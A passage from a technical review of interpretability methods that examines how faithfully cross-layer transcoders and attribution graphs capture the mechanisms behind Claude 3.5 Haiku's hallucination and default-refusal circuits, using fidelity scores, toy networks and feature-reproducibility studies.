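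The graphs describe the local replacement model, whose error terms guarantee that it matches the original model on the prompt it was built for. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. For example, $x^2$ and $2x - 1$ both equal 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 3$ they equal 9 and 5. The match on that prompt is therefore not evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Testing for a shared mechanism requires changing something inside both models and comparing the effects.

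### Completeness and replacement scores

Error terms fill whatever gap the features leave, so it is natural to ask how much of a graph depends on them. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this. Both start by dropping the signs of the edges and scaling them so that the edges entering each node sum to one:

$$\hat A_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{u \to v}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{u' \to v}|}.$$

Imagine walking backwards through the graph from the output, choosing each step at random with these probabilities. The walk stops when it reaches a prompt token or an error node, because neither has incoming edges. The *replacement score* is the probability that it stops at a token. If $t$ is the output node and $T$ is the set of prompt tokens, then

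$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{u \in T} B_{t,u}, \qquad B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I.$$

The *completeness score* looks at single steps. It takes the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v \left(1 - \sum_{r \in E} \hat A_{v,r}\right)}{\sum_v w_v},$$

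where $w_v$ is the influence of node $v$ and $E$ is the set of error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues give two representative graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The one built with per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. These scores are for individual graphs, so it is safer to read them as typical values than as averages over the whole test set.

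The two designs have similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores. A simple chain of features shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80% of each node's input comes from the feature before it and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.8 after one hop, $0.8^2 = 0.64$ after two and $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ after three. After three hops, about half of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, which nobody can trace, even though 80% of each node's input is explained.

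In another pair of example graphs, for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 hops with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. With these lengths, the chain formula gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. This is only an illustration, because real graphs branch and the path lengths and scores come from different prompts. Still, it suggests that the CLT's replacement score is higher mainly because its chains are shorter, and much less because it explains each step better. If the original network really does use the longer chain of steps, the CLT scores higher partly because it leaves some of them out.

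Pruning lowers the scores further. For a prompt that called for an acronym, a lightly pruned graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. The published hallucination diagrams were simplified by hand, and the team deliberately did not score diagrams of this kind because they often omit necessary but uninteresting features.

A graph can have a high replacement score and still be hard to understand. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from a model's own neurons. When every neuron is included, the replacement score is 1.0 and there is no error for error nodes to represent, but the result is just the original network, which is no easier to read.

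The scores can also fall as output agreement improves. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey and colleagues) describes finetuning a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero when the distributions are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

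Both scores have a more basic weakness as tests of the suppression claim. They ignore whether one feature excites or inhibits another, so a graph in which "known answer" features excited the "can't answer" features would score the same as one in which they inhibited them equally strongly. They also give inactive features no weight. On the Michael Jordan question, the scores would therefore reflect how well the features account for "Basketball", but not how well they explain why the "can't answer" features are inactive.

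### Changing both models and comparing the effects

Perturbation tests come closer to measuring mechanistic faithfulness. In one, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with the predicted influence between each pair of features in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

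This is decent evidence that the graphs pick out connections that matter, but part of the agreement is automatic. The team held attention fixed during the tests, so the direct effect of one feature on another depended on the same fixed weights in the graph and in the experiment. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are nearly guaranteed to confirm direct effects. Indirect effects are the informative cases, such as whether lowering feature A also lowers C when A excites B and B excites C.

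The test also provides little evidence about suppression. It uses absolute values, which hide whether one feature raised or lowered another. And it divides each change by the later feature's original activation, which is zero for an inactive refusal feature. The test therefore can't measure the case that matters most for the default-refusal account, in which researchers remove a "known entity" feature and an inactive "can't answer" feature turns on.

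A broader test compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole. The team made the same change in both models, subtracted the activations from the unchanged runs, and compared what remained at each later layer. Write $\Delta$ for the change in the original and $\hat\Delta$ for the change in the replacement. The two measures are

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\Delta \cdot \hat\Delta}{\|\Delta\|\,\|\hat\Delta\|}, \qquad \text{normalised error} = \frac{\|\hat\Delta - \Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

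One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. Two changes of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so at this distance the replacement model may get the size of an effect about right but its direction wrong by roughly 37 degrees.

The mismatch grows over later layers. The direction of the effect drifts gradually, but its size can be badly wrong, and larger dictionaries did worse on size. The team suspects the frozen normalisation factors are the cause. The original model rescales its vectors after a change, whereas the local replacement keeps the old scale, so the change can grow. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs on direction, so the CLT's large lead in replacement score doesn't carry over to this test.

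Suppose a feature for a familiar name is in an early layer and a refusal feature is near the end. A CLT graph might connect them in one or two hops, but in the original network the influence still has to pass through every layer in between. The mismatch between the two models grows with the number of layers crossed, even when the graph shows few hops. Ameisen and colleagues found that predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers downstream and much worse after many layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for a link between "known answer" and "can't answer" features a few layers apart than for the name's effect on the final refusal.

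The overall direction may still be right. Many of the team's steering experiments gave the expected results, which Ameisen and colleagues admit seems at odds with the rapid decay. They suggest that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level. Familiar names could well lower refusal in Haiku even if the model does not use the particular chain of features in the diagram.

The figures from *Circuit Tracing* come from these models:

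| Measure | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token match, largest CLT | 50% | 18-layer model |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 18-layer model |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Completeness and replacement, example CLT graph | 0.80 and 0.61 | 18-layer model |
| Average path length, example CLT graph | 2.3 hops | 18-layer model |
| Graph influence against ablation effect | correlation of 0.72 | not named |
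| Effects one layer after a change | cosine about 0.8, error about 0.4 | 18-layer model |

The team found the refusal circuit in Haiku, and the table's only fidelity figure for that model is a reconstruction error.

### What error nodes hide

An average score can hide prompts on which tracing fails. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a prompt that used scrambled spelling and capital letters to ask for malware. The team could see refusal features at the end of the prompt but couldn't trace what had activated them, because almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes. This refusal concerned a harmful request, but the same difficulty could arise with any unusual input. In the landscape report, Lindsey and colleagues write that in many cases error nodes are too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

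This is likely to happen with names, because even a dictionary of 30 million features is too small to have a feature for everything a large model knows. Michael Jordan is famous enough to have his own features, but a minor academic may not be, and whatever Haiku has stored about such a person would then end up partly in the error terms. If so, the graphs would be least informative about half-familiar names, the same names for which the account predicts wrongful suppression.

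Error terms also cause a problem in the perturbation tests, because the local replacement model holds them constant. If changing a name feature in the original model also changes something the dictionary doesn't capture, the replacement's error term doesn't reflect that change. This may explain part of the growing mismatch in later layers.

### What frozen attention leaves out

A graph with frozen attention can miss the main step of a computation. When Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from three options, it correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features at the tokens of option B but did not show why the model attended to those tokens rather than to the other two options. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

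Frozen attention is a particular concern for the default-refusal account because Ferrando and colleagues, using SAEs, reported that entity features act partly by changing where later attention heads attend. A graph with frozen attention can't show this effect. The perturbation tests above can't show it either, because they held attention fixed in both the original model and the replacement. Recognition could therefore influence refusal both by directly inhibiting "can't answer" features and by changing how much information later heads collect from the name, but the original graphs can show only the direct inhibition.

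In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before the step that turns attention scores into weights, the score between two positions is a product of their residual-stream vectors, $x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k$. Here $q$ is the position that is looking, $k$ is a position it might look at, and the matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the attention head. If each vector is a sum of SAE features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

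$$x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k} \left(v_i^T W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors},$$

where $a_i^q$ and $a_j^k$ are activations and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. On the World War II question, they found that the relevant heads were drawn to "correct answer" features at option B, and they tested this by moving those features to the other options.

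The new method has drawbacks of its own. Chains of attention heads make the number of possible paths between distant transcoder features grow exponentially, so Kamath and colleagues built their graphs from SAEs at every layer. As a result, influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied. They tried two alternatives, but accumulated error dominated the results. The method also explains individual attention scores but does not automatically show how positions compete for attention, which matters when a head attends to one token because another token's score has fallen. Error nodes also reappeared, and in the World War II example they obscured how the "correct answer" features arose from the question.

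None of the cases in that paper concerns unfamiliar names or refusals for lack of knowledge. However, on a prompt about an aunt named Mary Sue, certain heads appeared to generally tend to attend to names. Applying the same analysis to the Jordan and Batkin prompts could help check whether familiarity changes what such heads do.

Researchers have since done more work on attention. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which heads compare positions into a few interpretable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further until its attention is sparse. After this training, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads, on average, were needed to account for 90% of the attribution behind an edge. The resulting graphs are simpler,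 but they describe the retrained model rather than the original. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) released an interactive tool for examining individual heads. These methods make it easier to study how recognition affects attention, but the 2025 hallucination graphs still lack that information.

### Newer transcoders and the choice of test prompts

Open-source transcoders now have higher scores than those in *Circuit Tracing*. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, March 2026) presents a library for training CLTs and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models are small, and the paper does not describe the prompts used for these averages. The library still freezes attention, which the paper lists as the first thing to improve.

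Results on a larger model were lower. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, and their best one had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness of 0.902. They used 100 prompts and, like Ameisen and colleagues, excluded trivial ones. They kept a prompt only if the model predicted the right token with a probability below about 82%, and the token was rare in general text and absent from the prompt. The two studies used different models, dictionaries and prompts, so how much each difference contributes to the gap between 0.8 and 0.617 is unknown.

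The replacement score can also be high when reconstruction is poor. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison of four designs, the one with the worst reconstruction, which left 32% of the variance unexplained, had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features (452 per token, against 360 for the best design), which gave influence more routes that avoid error nodes.

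Both scores depend on the prompts, even when the dictionary stays the same. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports them for graphs of 300 conversations with two, four or six turns, and both were higher for longer conversations. The reason is still unclear, but longer conversations may spread the computation over more features.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how chat models store and retrieve facts about a user. Its replacement models for four sizes of Qwen3 matched the original models' next token on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts, compared with 50% for the 18-layer model. A better design is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Qwen3 replacements used per-layer transcoders, which did worse than CLTs on this measure in Ameisen and colleagues' tests.

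The prompts are a more likely explanation for the match. Each ended with the fixed opening of a structured reply, which left few plausible continuations. In one of the three tasks, the next word had to be one of four commands. Ameisen and colleagues set their confidence limit to exclude tokens this easy to predict. Mao and colleagues also don't specify whether their replacement models recomputed attention or copied it from the original, and copying it would make a match easier.

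In the smallest model that Mao and colleagues studied, the replacement matched the original on 98.7% of prompts. But when they removed the ten most important features for extracting facts from a conversation, the probability of the answer changed hardly more than when they removed random features. They conclude that the model has no detectable circuit for this task, and they take the high agreement to rule out a poor dictionary as the explanation. That inference from high agreement seems too quick, because the dictionary could miss the features the model uses to extract facts and the replacement could still predict the same token when the format of the reply nearly determines it.

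A fidelity test for the default-refusal account would need prompts with uncertain outcomes. One could ask Haiku about familiar, obscure and invented people, run the replacement model on the same questions without error terms, and count how often both decline, both answer correctly and both give the same false answer. If the replacement model declined to name a paper by Karpathy where Haiku invents one, its features would be missing part of what produces the hallucination. Ameisen and colleagues report no such test.

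## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Mechanistic faithfulness is hard to check in a trained language model because nobody knows the original mechanism. Perturbation tests can't establish faithfulness, because two different mechanisms may respond alike to every change that someone tries. Researchers can check it directly only in a network whose weights they have set by hand. They then know every step of the computation, and can train a transcoder on the network to see whether it learns the same steps.

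Researchers have tested transcoders on two tiny networks with known mechanisms, one that computes absolute values and one that evaluates a logical formula. Both times, the transcoder learned a mechanism that the network does not use.

### A repeated input

The simpler example comes from Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note published by Anthropic in August 2025. Olah presents the results as very preliminary. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

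$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Olah trained a transcoder on lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned the two-neuron solution almost exactly.

Olah then made one particular list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear about 5% of the time. The network itself was the same as before, but the transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$. Its contribution is

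$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the list $p$ the dot product $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and outputs exactly $p$. If one of the three ones is missing, the dot product is 2 and the feature is silent. The ordinary features for the first three positions were still in the dictionary, but they had shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$.

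Reconstruction can stay good because the new feature gives the right answer on $p$, which is its own absolute value, and the ordinary features handle the other lists. The sparsity penalty favours the new feature because the original method needs three active features for $p$ and the new one needs only itself. Olah found that such features formed only when there was both repetition and pressure for sparsity, and that the product of the two controlled whether they formed.

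A small change to the input shows the difference. If the first number in $p$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the real network returns 0.9, 1 and 1. In the transcoder, the dot product falls to 2.9 and the feature's activation to 0.9, so all three outputs fall to 0.9 (assuming the ordinary features stay inactive). Anyone who traced the transcoder on $p$ would conclude that each output depends on three inputs, although each output of the real network depends on only one.

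Olah's remedy was to train the transcoder to respond correctly to small changes. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. Olah added a penalty proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_v \left\| J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\, v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\, v \right\|^2,$$

where $J_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ and $J_{\mathrm{TC}}$ are the Jacobians of the original layer and the transcoder, and $v$ is a random direction. Sampling directions is much cheaper than comparing the whole matrices. The penalty removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three positions remained slightly distorted.

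Matching the Jacobian may not work as well in a language model. A transcoder can match the model's slopes more closely without learning the mechanism, by forming features with large weights that are barely active. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will include slopes that have nothing to do with the concept, and a good transcoder should leave them out.

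Two studies have measured the match in trained models. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the similarity between the Jacobians seemed to get worse as transcoders grew on the 18-layer model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a similarity of about 0.3 (1 would be a perfect match) for one layer of the open model Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of that similarity came from features whose weights closely matched those of a single neuron, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

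These numbers are low, but some mismatch is inevitable because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian cannot exceed the number of active features. A value of 0.3 does not mean that 70% of the mechanism is false. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues propose replacing the features with linear maps that are active on few inputs and do not have this limit. In their tests, these maps matched the original's slopes better, and the match was more stable as the dictionaries grew. The hallucination graphs, however, used an ordinary CLT.

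### A formula that takes two steps

A CLT has a further way to go wrong, because its features can write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, by Georg Lange and colleagues, demonstrates this with a network that has two MLP layers and no attention. It takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 for true or −1 for false, and evaluates the formula ($a$ XOR $b$) AND ($c$ XOR $d$). XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs in pairs:

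$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

A single neuron in the second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

When $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$ and $d=1$, $a-b-1$ is 1, so $e=1$, and $b-a-1$ is −3, so $f=0$. Similarly, $g=0$ and $h=1$. The second layer computes $1+0+0+1-1=1$, so the formula is true. If $d$ changes to −1, $c$ and $d$ no longer differ, $h$ falls to 0, and the second layer computes $1-1=0$.

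Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure for sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, yet none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced both layers' outputs by working as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the formula true, and wrote the correct intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected pairs that did not differ and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero.

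Such a feature is easy to write by hand. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$ equals 1 on the input worked through above and 0 on the other fifteen. A CLT feature with this activation can write $e=1$ and $h=1$ into the first layer's output and $i=1$ into the second's. In the real network, $e$ and $h$ produce $i$, but in the CLT all three come straight from the inputs, so a graph would show the inputs causing the answer and leave out the step in between.

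The original network relies on the second step, since it stopped working when Lange and colleagues cut the interaction between the two layers. They also trained per-layer transcoders on the same network, and these learned the second step, with a second-layer feature that reads only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Per-layer transcoders can't use the same shortcut, because a first-layer feature can't write to the second layer's output. But they aren't always faithful, since the unfaithful transcoder in Olah's example also covered a single layer.

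Olah mentions one reason to think that unfaithfulness is limited. A transcoder has to match the original model's state after every layer, and two sorting programs whose memory contents agree after every operation are probably running the same algorithm. This argument is weaker for CLTs, because the CLT in the Boolean example matched the state after both layers but calculated the second state from the inputs instead of from the first.

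### Why the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts

The shortcut incurs a low sparsity penalty because the CLT's penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Joining $N$ vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length $\sqrt N$, whereas $N$ separate features would each be penalized for a vector of length 1. If activations and the constant $c$ are all 1, and we leave out the overall weight $\lambda$, one feature that writes to two layers has a penalty of $\tanh(\sqrt 2) \approx 0.89$, while two features that write to one layer each have a total penalty of $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$. As $c$ grows, these penalties approach 1 and 2. A CLT therefore incurs a smaller penalty if a feature that is already active also produces the output of a later one.

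A lookup table for four true-or-false inputs may need up to 16 rows, and each further input doubles that number. The penalty applies only to features that are active on a given input, so even a huge table incurs little penalty if few of its rows are active at once. But the dictionary needs room for every row, and its size is limited. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts of this kind may be infeasible for many computations in a real language model. The penalty favors such shortcuts in any CLT trained with it, but how often training produces them has to be tested.

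Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers scales with about $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$. They had not tried it. In the online discussion of their work, a reader who had tried something similar on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. This may be because the hyperbolic tangent in the penalty levels off, so a strongly active feature receives roughly the same penalty however many layers it writes to.

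### Signs of shortcuts in language models

If CLTs move work into early features, more features should be active in early layers than in later ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT had many more active features in the first layer than in later ones, often more than three times as many. Per-layer transcoders trained together on the same data had similar numbers in every layer, which makes it unlikely that the first layer simply has more to represent.

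They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, adding up how much the features in each layer contributed to the most likely next token. With per-layer transcoders, the running total rose steadily through the network, but with the CLT, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers. The text describes 60 prompts, divided equally between memorised passages, hand-written prompts and random sentences from the internet, while the figure caption gives 45. This discrepancy hardly matters because the contrast between the two results is so large. A bigger weakness is that the per-layer transcoders and the CLT came from different projects, so they may differ in more than design.

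Even a faithful CLT should show a concentration in early layers. CLTs are designed for cases where several layers strengthen the same concept, and they represent such a concept with one early feature that writes to all of those layers. Lange and colleagues concede that a concept that really persists for ten layers can look identical to a shortcut across ten layers. They suggest distinguishing the two by cutting the link between the layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only repeats what is already there, and break if it transforms the earlier result into something new.

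The chain of features that the CLT collapsed on the Copenhagen prompt may include both cases. In the per-layer graph for this prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two sets then reinforced each other. The CLT graph showed neither interaction. Merging repeated Copenhagen features loses little, and Ameisen and colleagues note that it also makes tracing more reliable, because one missing link in a long chain can stop a researcher from following it. But going from Copenhagen to Denmark is a reasoning step, and they do not establish whether the original model performs it.

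Lange and colleagues give a more detailed example from the text of the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with a probability close to 100%. In the per-layer graph, the prediction came from two groups of late features. One promoted "sell" and related words. The other was active on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more verbs in the same form. On this reading, the model applies general knowledge of grammar even to text it has memorised, and adds a small correction for the exact word. The CLT graph looks much more like pure memorisation, because its "sell" features connected mostly to first- and second-layer features, many of which represented single tokens.

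The verb features are hard to dismiss as an artefact. Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 passages containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the verb-list passages and in none of the controls. Steering them negatively changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT. The steering results show that the model responds to these directions, but not that they are a necessary step in predicting "sell". Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be accurate for this prompt, with the per-layer transcoders introducing structure that the model does not use.

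*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds preliminary evidence from two open CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its weights resembled those of any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. In per-layer transcoders, the features that matched the original's slopes were the ones that resembled neurons, so the study suggests that connections across layers are not faithful. This inference assumes that the result for per-layer transcoders also holds for CLTs, whose slopes the study did not measure.

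### Whether a wrong route matters

In the discussion, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the Boolean network on values other than 1 and −1. Lange liked the test but thought faithfulness was a stronger requirement than correct prediction. For example, two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and comparing their answers would not tell them apart.

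The Boolean network itself supports Lange's point. Suppose one builds the answer by hand from four features of the kind shown above, one for each input that makes the formula true:

$$\begin{aligned} i_{\text{table}} ={}& \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ &+ \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3). \end{aligned}$$

This equals the original network's $i$ on all 16 training inputs, and also whenever the four inputs take any values between −1 and 1. To find a difference, one has to go outside that range or interfere with the intermediate step:

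| Case | Original network's answer | Lookup table's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$, $d=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-0.8$, $d=0.8$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $a=3$, $b=c=d=0$ | 1 | 0 |
| First case, with $e$ set to 0 after the first layer | 0 | 1 |

The trained CLT's features need not have exactly these weights, so it may fail on different inputs. But the example shows that a replacement model can perfectly predict the original model's answers on a wide range of new inputs and still be wrong about what happens when someone changes an intermediate value. The reader's standard seems reasonable for anyone who only wants to predict a model's answers, but someone who wants to reduce hallucination by restoring a refusal signal needs the intermediate steps to be right.

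Another reader thought the licence example might show only that the CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that this was the point, because the penalty makes CLTs more likely to miss features in the middle layers. The reply makes a pattern plausible, but one example can't establish how common it is, and Lange said the team was working on more cases. Lange also said the team could not explain why CLTs fail on memorised sequences. If CLTs are so well suited to acting as lookup tables, one would expect them to do best on memorised text.

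### What this means for the hallucination graphs

Nobody has shown that Haiku's CLT skipped or rerouted a step in the hallucination graphs. The CLT did not reduce them to a single step, because the published graph for Michael Jordan has "known entity" and "known answer" features between the features for his name and those for refusal. But Haiku may take further steps that the graph does not show, or may not use the steps shown in that order.

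Like the fidelity measurements, this concern applies much more to the default and suppression claims than to the recognition claim. Olah makes a similar distinction, saying that features can accurately describe what a model's activations contain even if they misrepresent how the model computed them.

For suppression, the missing step could be a check on whether the model has found the fact it needs. Haiku might first recognise a name, then look for the requested fact, and turn off refusal only if the search seems to succeed. A CLT could merge the search into the earlier features and show recognition inhibiting refusal directly. The Karpathy error would then look like a familiar name switching off refusal, when the fault was in the search. The default claim could be wrong for a similar reason. An edge from chat features to "can't answer" features might stand for a longer route that operates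 only when the user asks a factual question, in which case refusal would not be the default for chats in general.

Olah's example suggests another problem. A transcoder may learn a shortcut for one input when that input is repeated in the training data and there is pressure for sparsity. Michael Jordan's name probably appeared many times in the data used to train the CLT, while Michael Batkin is an invented name, so the dictionary might represent Jordan through a shortcut that Haiku does not have. Part of the contrast between the two graphs would then come from the dictionary. But the effect may be weaker or absent, because a name that appears in many different sentences is not an exact repeat like Olah's list.

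Interventions in Haiku provide some protection against errors in the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that changing a feature and observing the original model's output is a check partly independent of the replacement, because a wrong replacement would tend to predict effects that do not occur. But in the Boolean network, a prediction can be correct for the wrong reason. Subtracting what the lookup feature writes to the first layer's output makes $e$ and $h$ fall to 0 in the original network, and the second layer then gives 0. The CLT graph predicts the same result, although it leaves out the step that produced it.

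A more informative experiment would cut the link between layers, as has been suggested. Researchers could let Haiku process Jordan's name normally, then remove the "known entity" signal just before the layers where the "can't answer" features form, leaving the other information about him in place. If the "can't answer" features became active, the signal would be one of the steps that suppress them. If they stayed inactive, something else about the name would be enough to keep them off.

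## What changes when the feature dictionary changes

The labels in the hallucination diagrams all come from a single feature dictionary for Haiku. Training such a dictionary starts from random numbers set by a seed. With another seed, Anthropic might have obtained the same "known entity" and "can't answer" features, or a dictionary that divides the model's activity differently. This uncertainty affects the recognition, default and suppression claims, because a feature can explain the model only if it exists in the model and not just in one dictionary.

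### Counting matches between two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random seed. SAE features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match them between SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one to one, to maximize the average cosine similarity between paired vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular). They ran the matching once on encoder vectors and once on decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

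By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding more seeds increased the overlap only a little. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one were missing from all the others.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the closest feature in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature would appear in another dictionary.

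The threshold matters because a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and two dictionaries can miss it while representing the same information. Suppose one dictionary has three features along perpendicular directions $x$, $y$ and $z$, each of length 1, and another has

$$u = \tfrac{1}{3}(2x + 2y - z), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{3}(-x + 2y + 2z), \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{3}(2x - y + 2z).$$

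The new directions are also perpendicular and of length 1. The highest cosine between an old direction and a new one is 2/3, so none of the features match at a threshold of 0.7, but all three do at 0.65. Yet the two sets span the same three-dimensional space.

### How the share depends on size and design

Later studies used the same threshold but got very different shares. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector and is not a chat model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Both studies compared only decoder vectors, which is a looser test. The transcoder figures below come from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*.

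| Dictionaries compared | Features in each | Vectors that must match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| SAEs, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
| SAEs, GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder | 75% on average |
| SAEs, Gemini embedding model | 512; 4,096; 32,768 | decoder | 91.8%; 87.0%; 54.5% |
| Transcoders, Gemma 3 4B | 32,000; 1 million | encoder and decoder | about 30%; about 2% |

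As dictionaries get larger, a smaller share of their features match across dictionaries, but the number of matching features still grows. In the Gemini SAEs, that number rose from 470 to 17,856. Peng and colleagues also found that about 73% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAE had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. At the larger sizes, the features that persisted tended to be active on more texts.

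The transcoder result is more relevant, because the hallucination graphs also use a transcoder, and it is more discouraging. Increasing the number of features from 32,000 to a million raised the number of shared features only from 9,800 to 22,000. About 7,600 of those 9,800 closely matched a single neuron of the original model. Features that no single neuron represents, which are the reason to train a transcoder, were much less reproducible.

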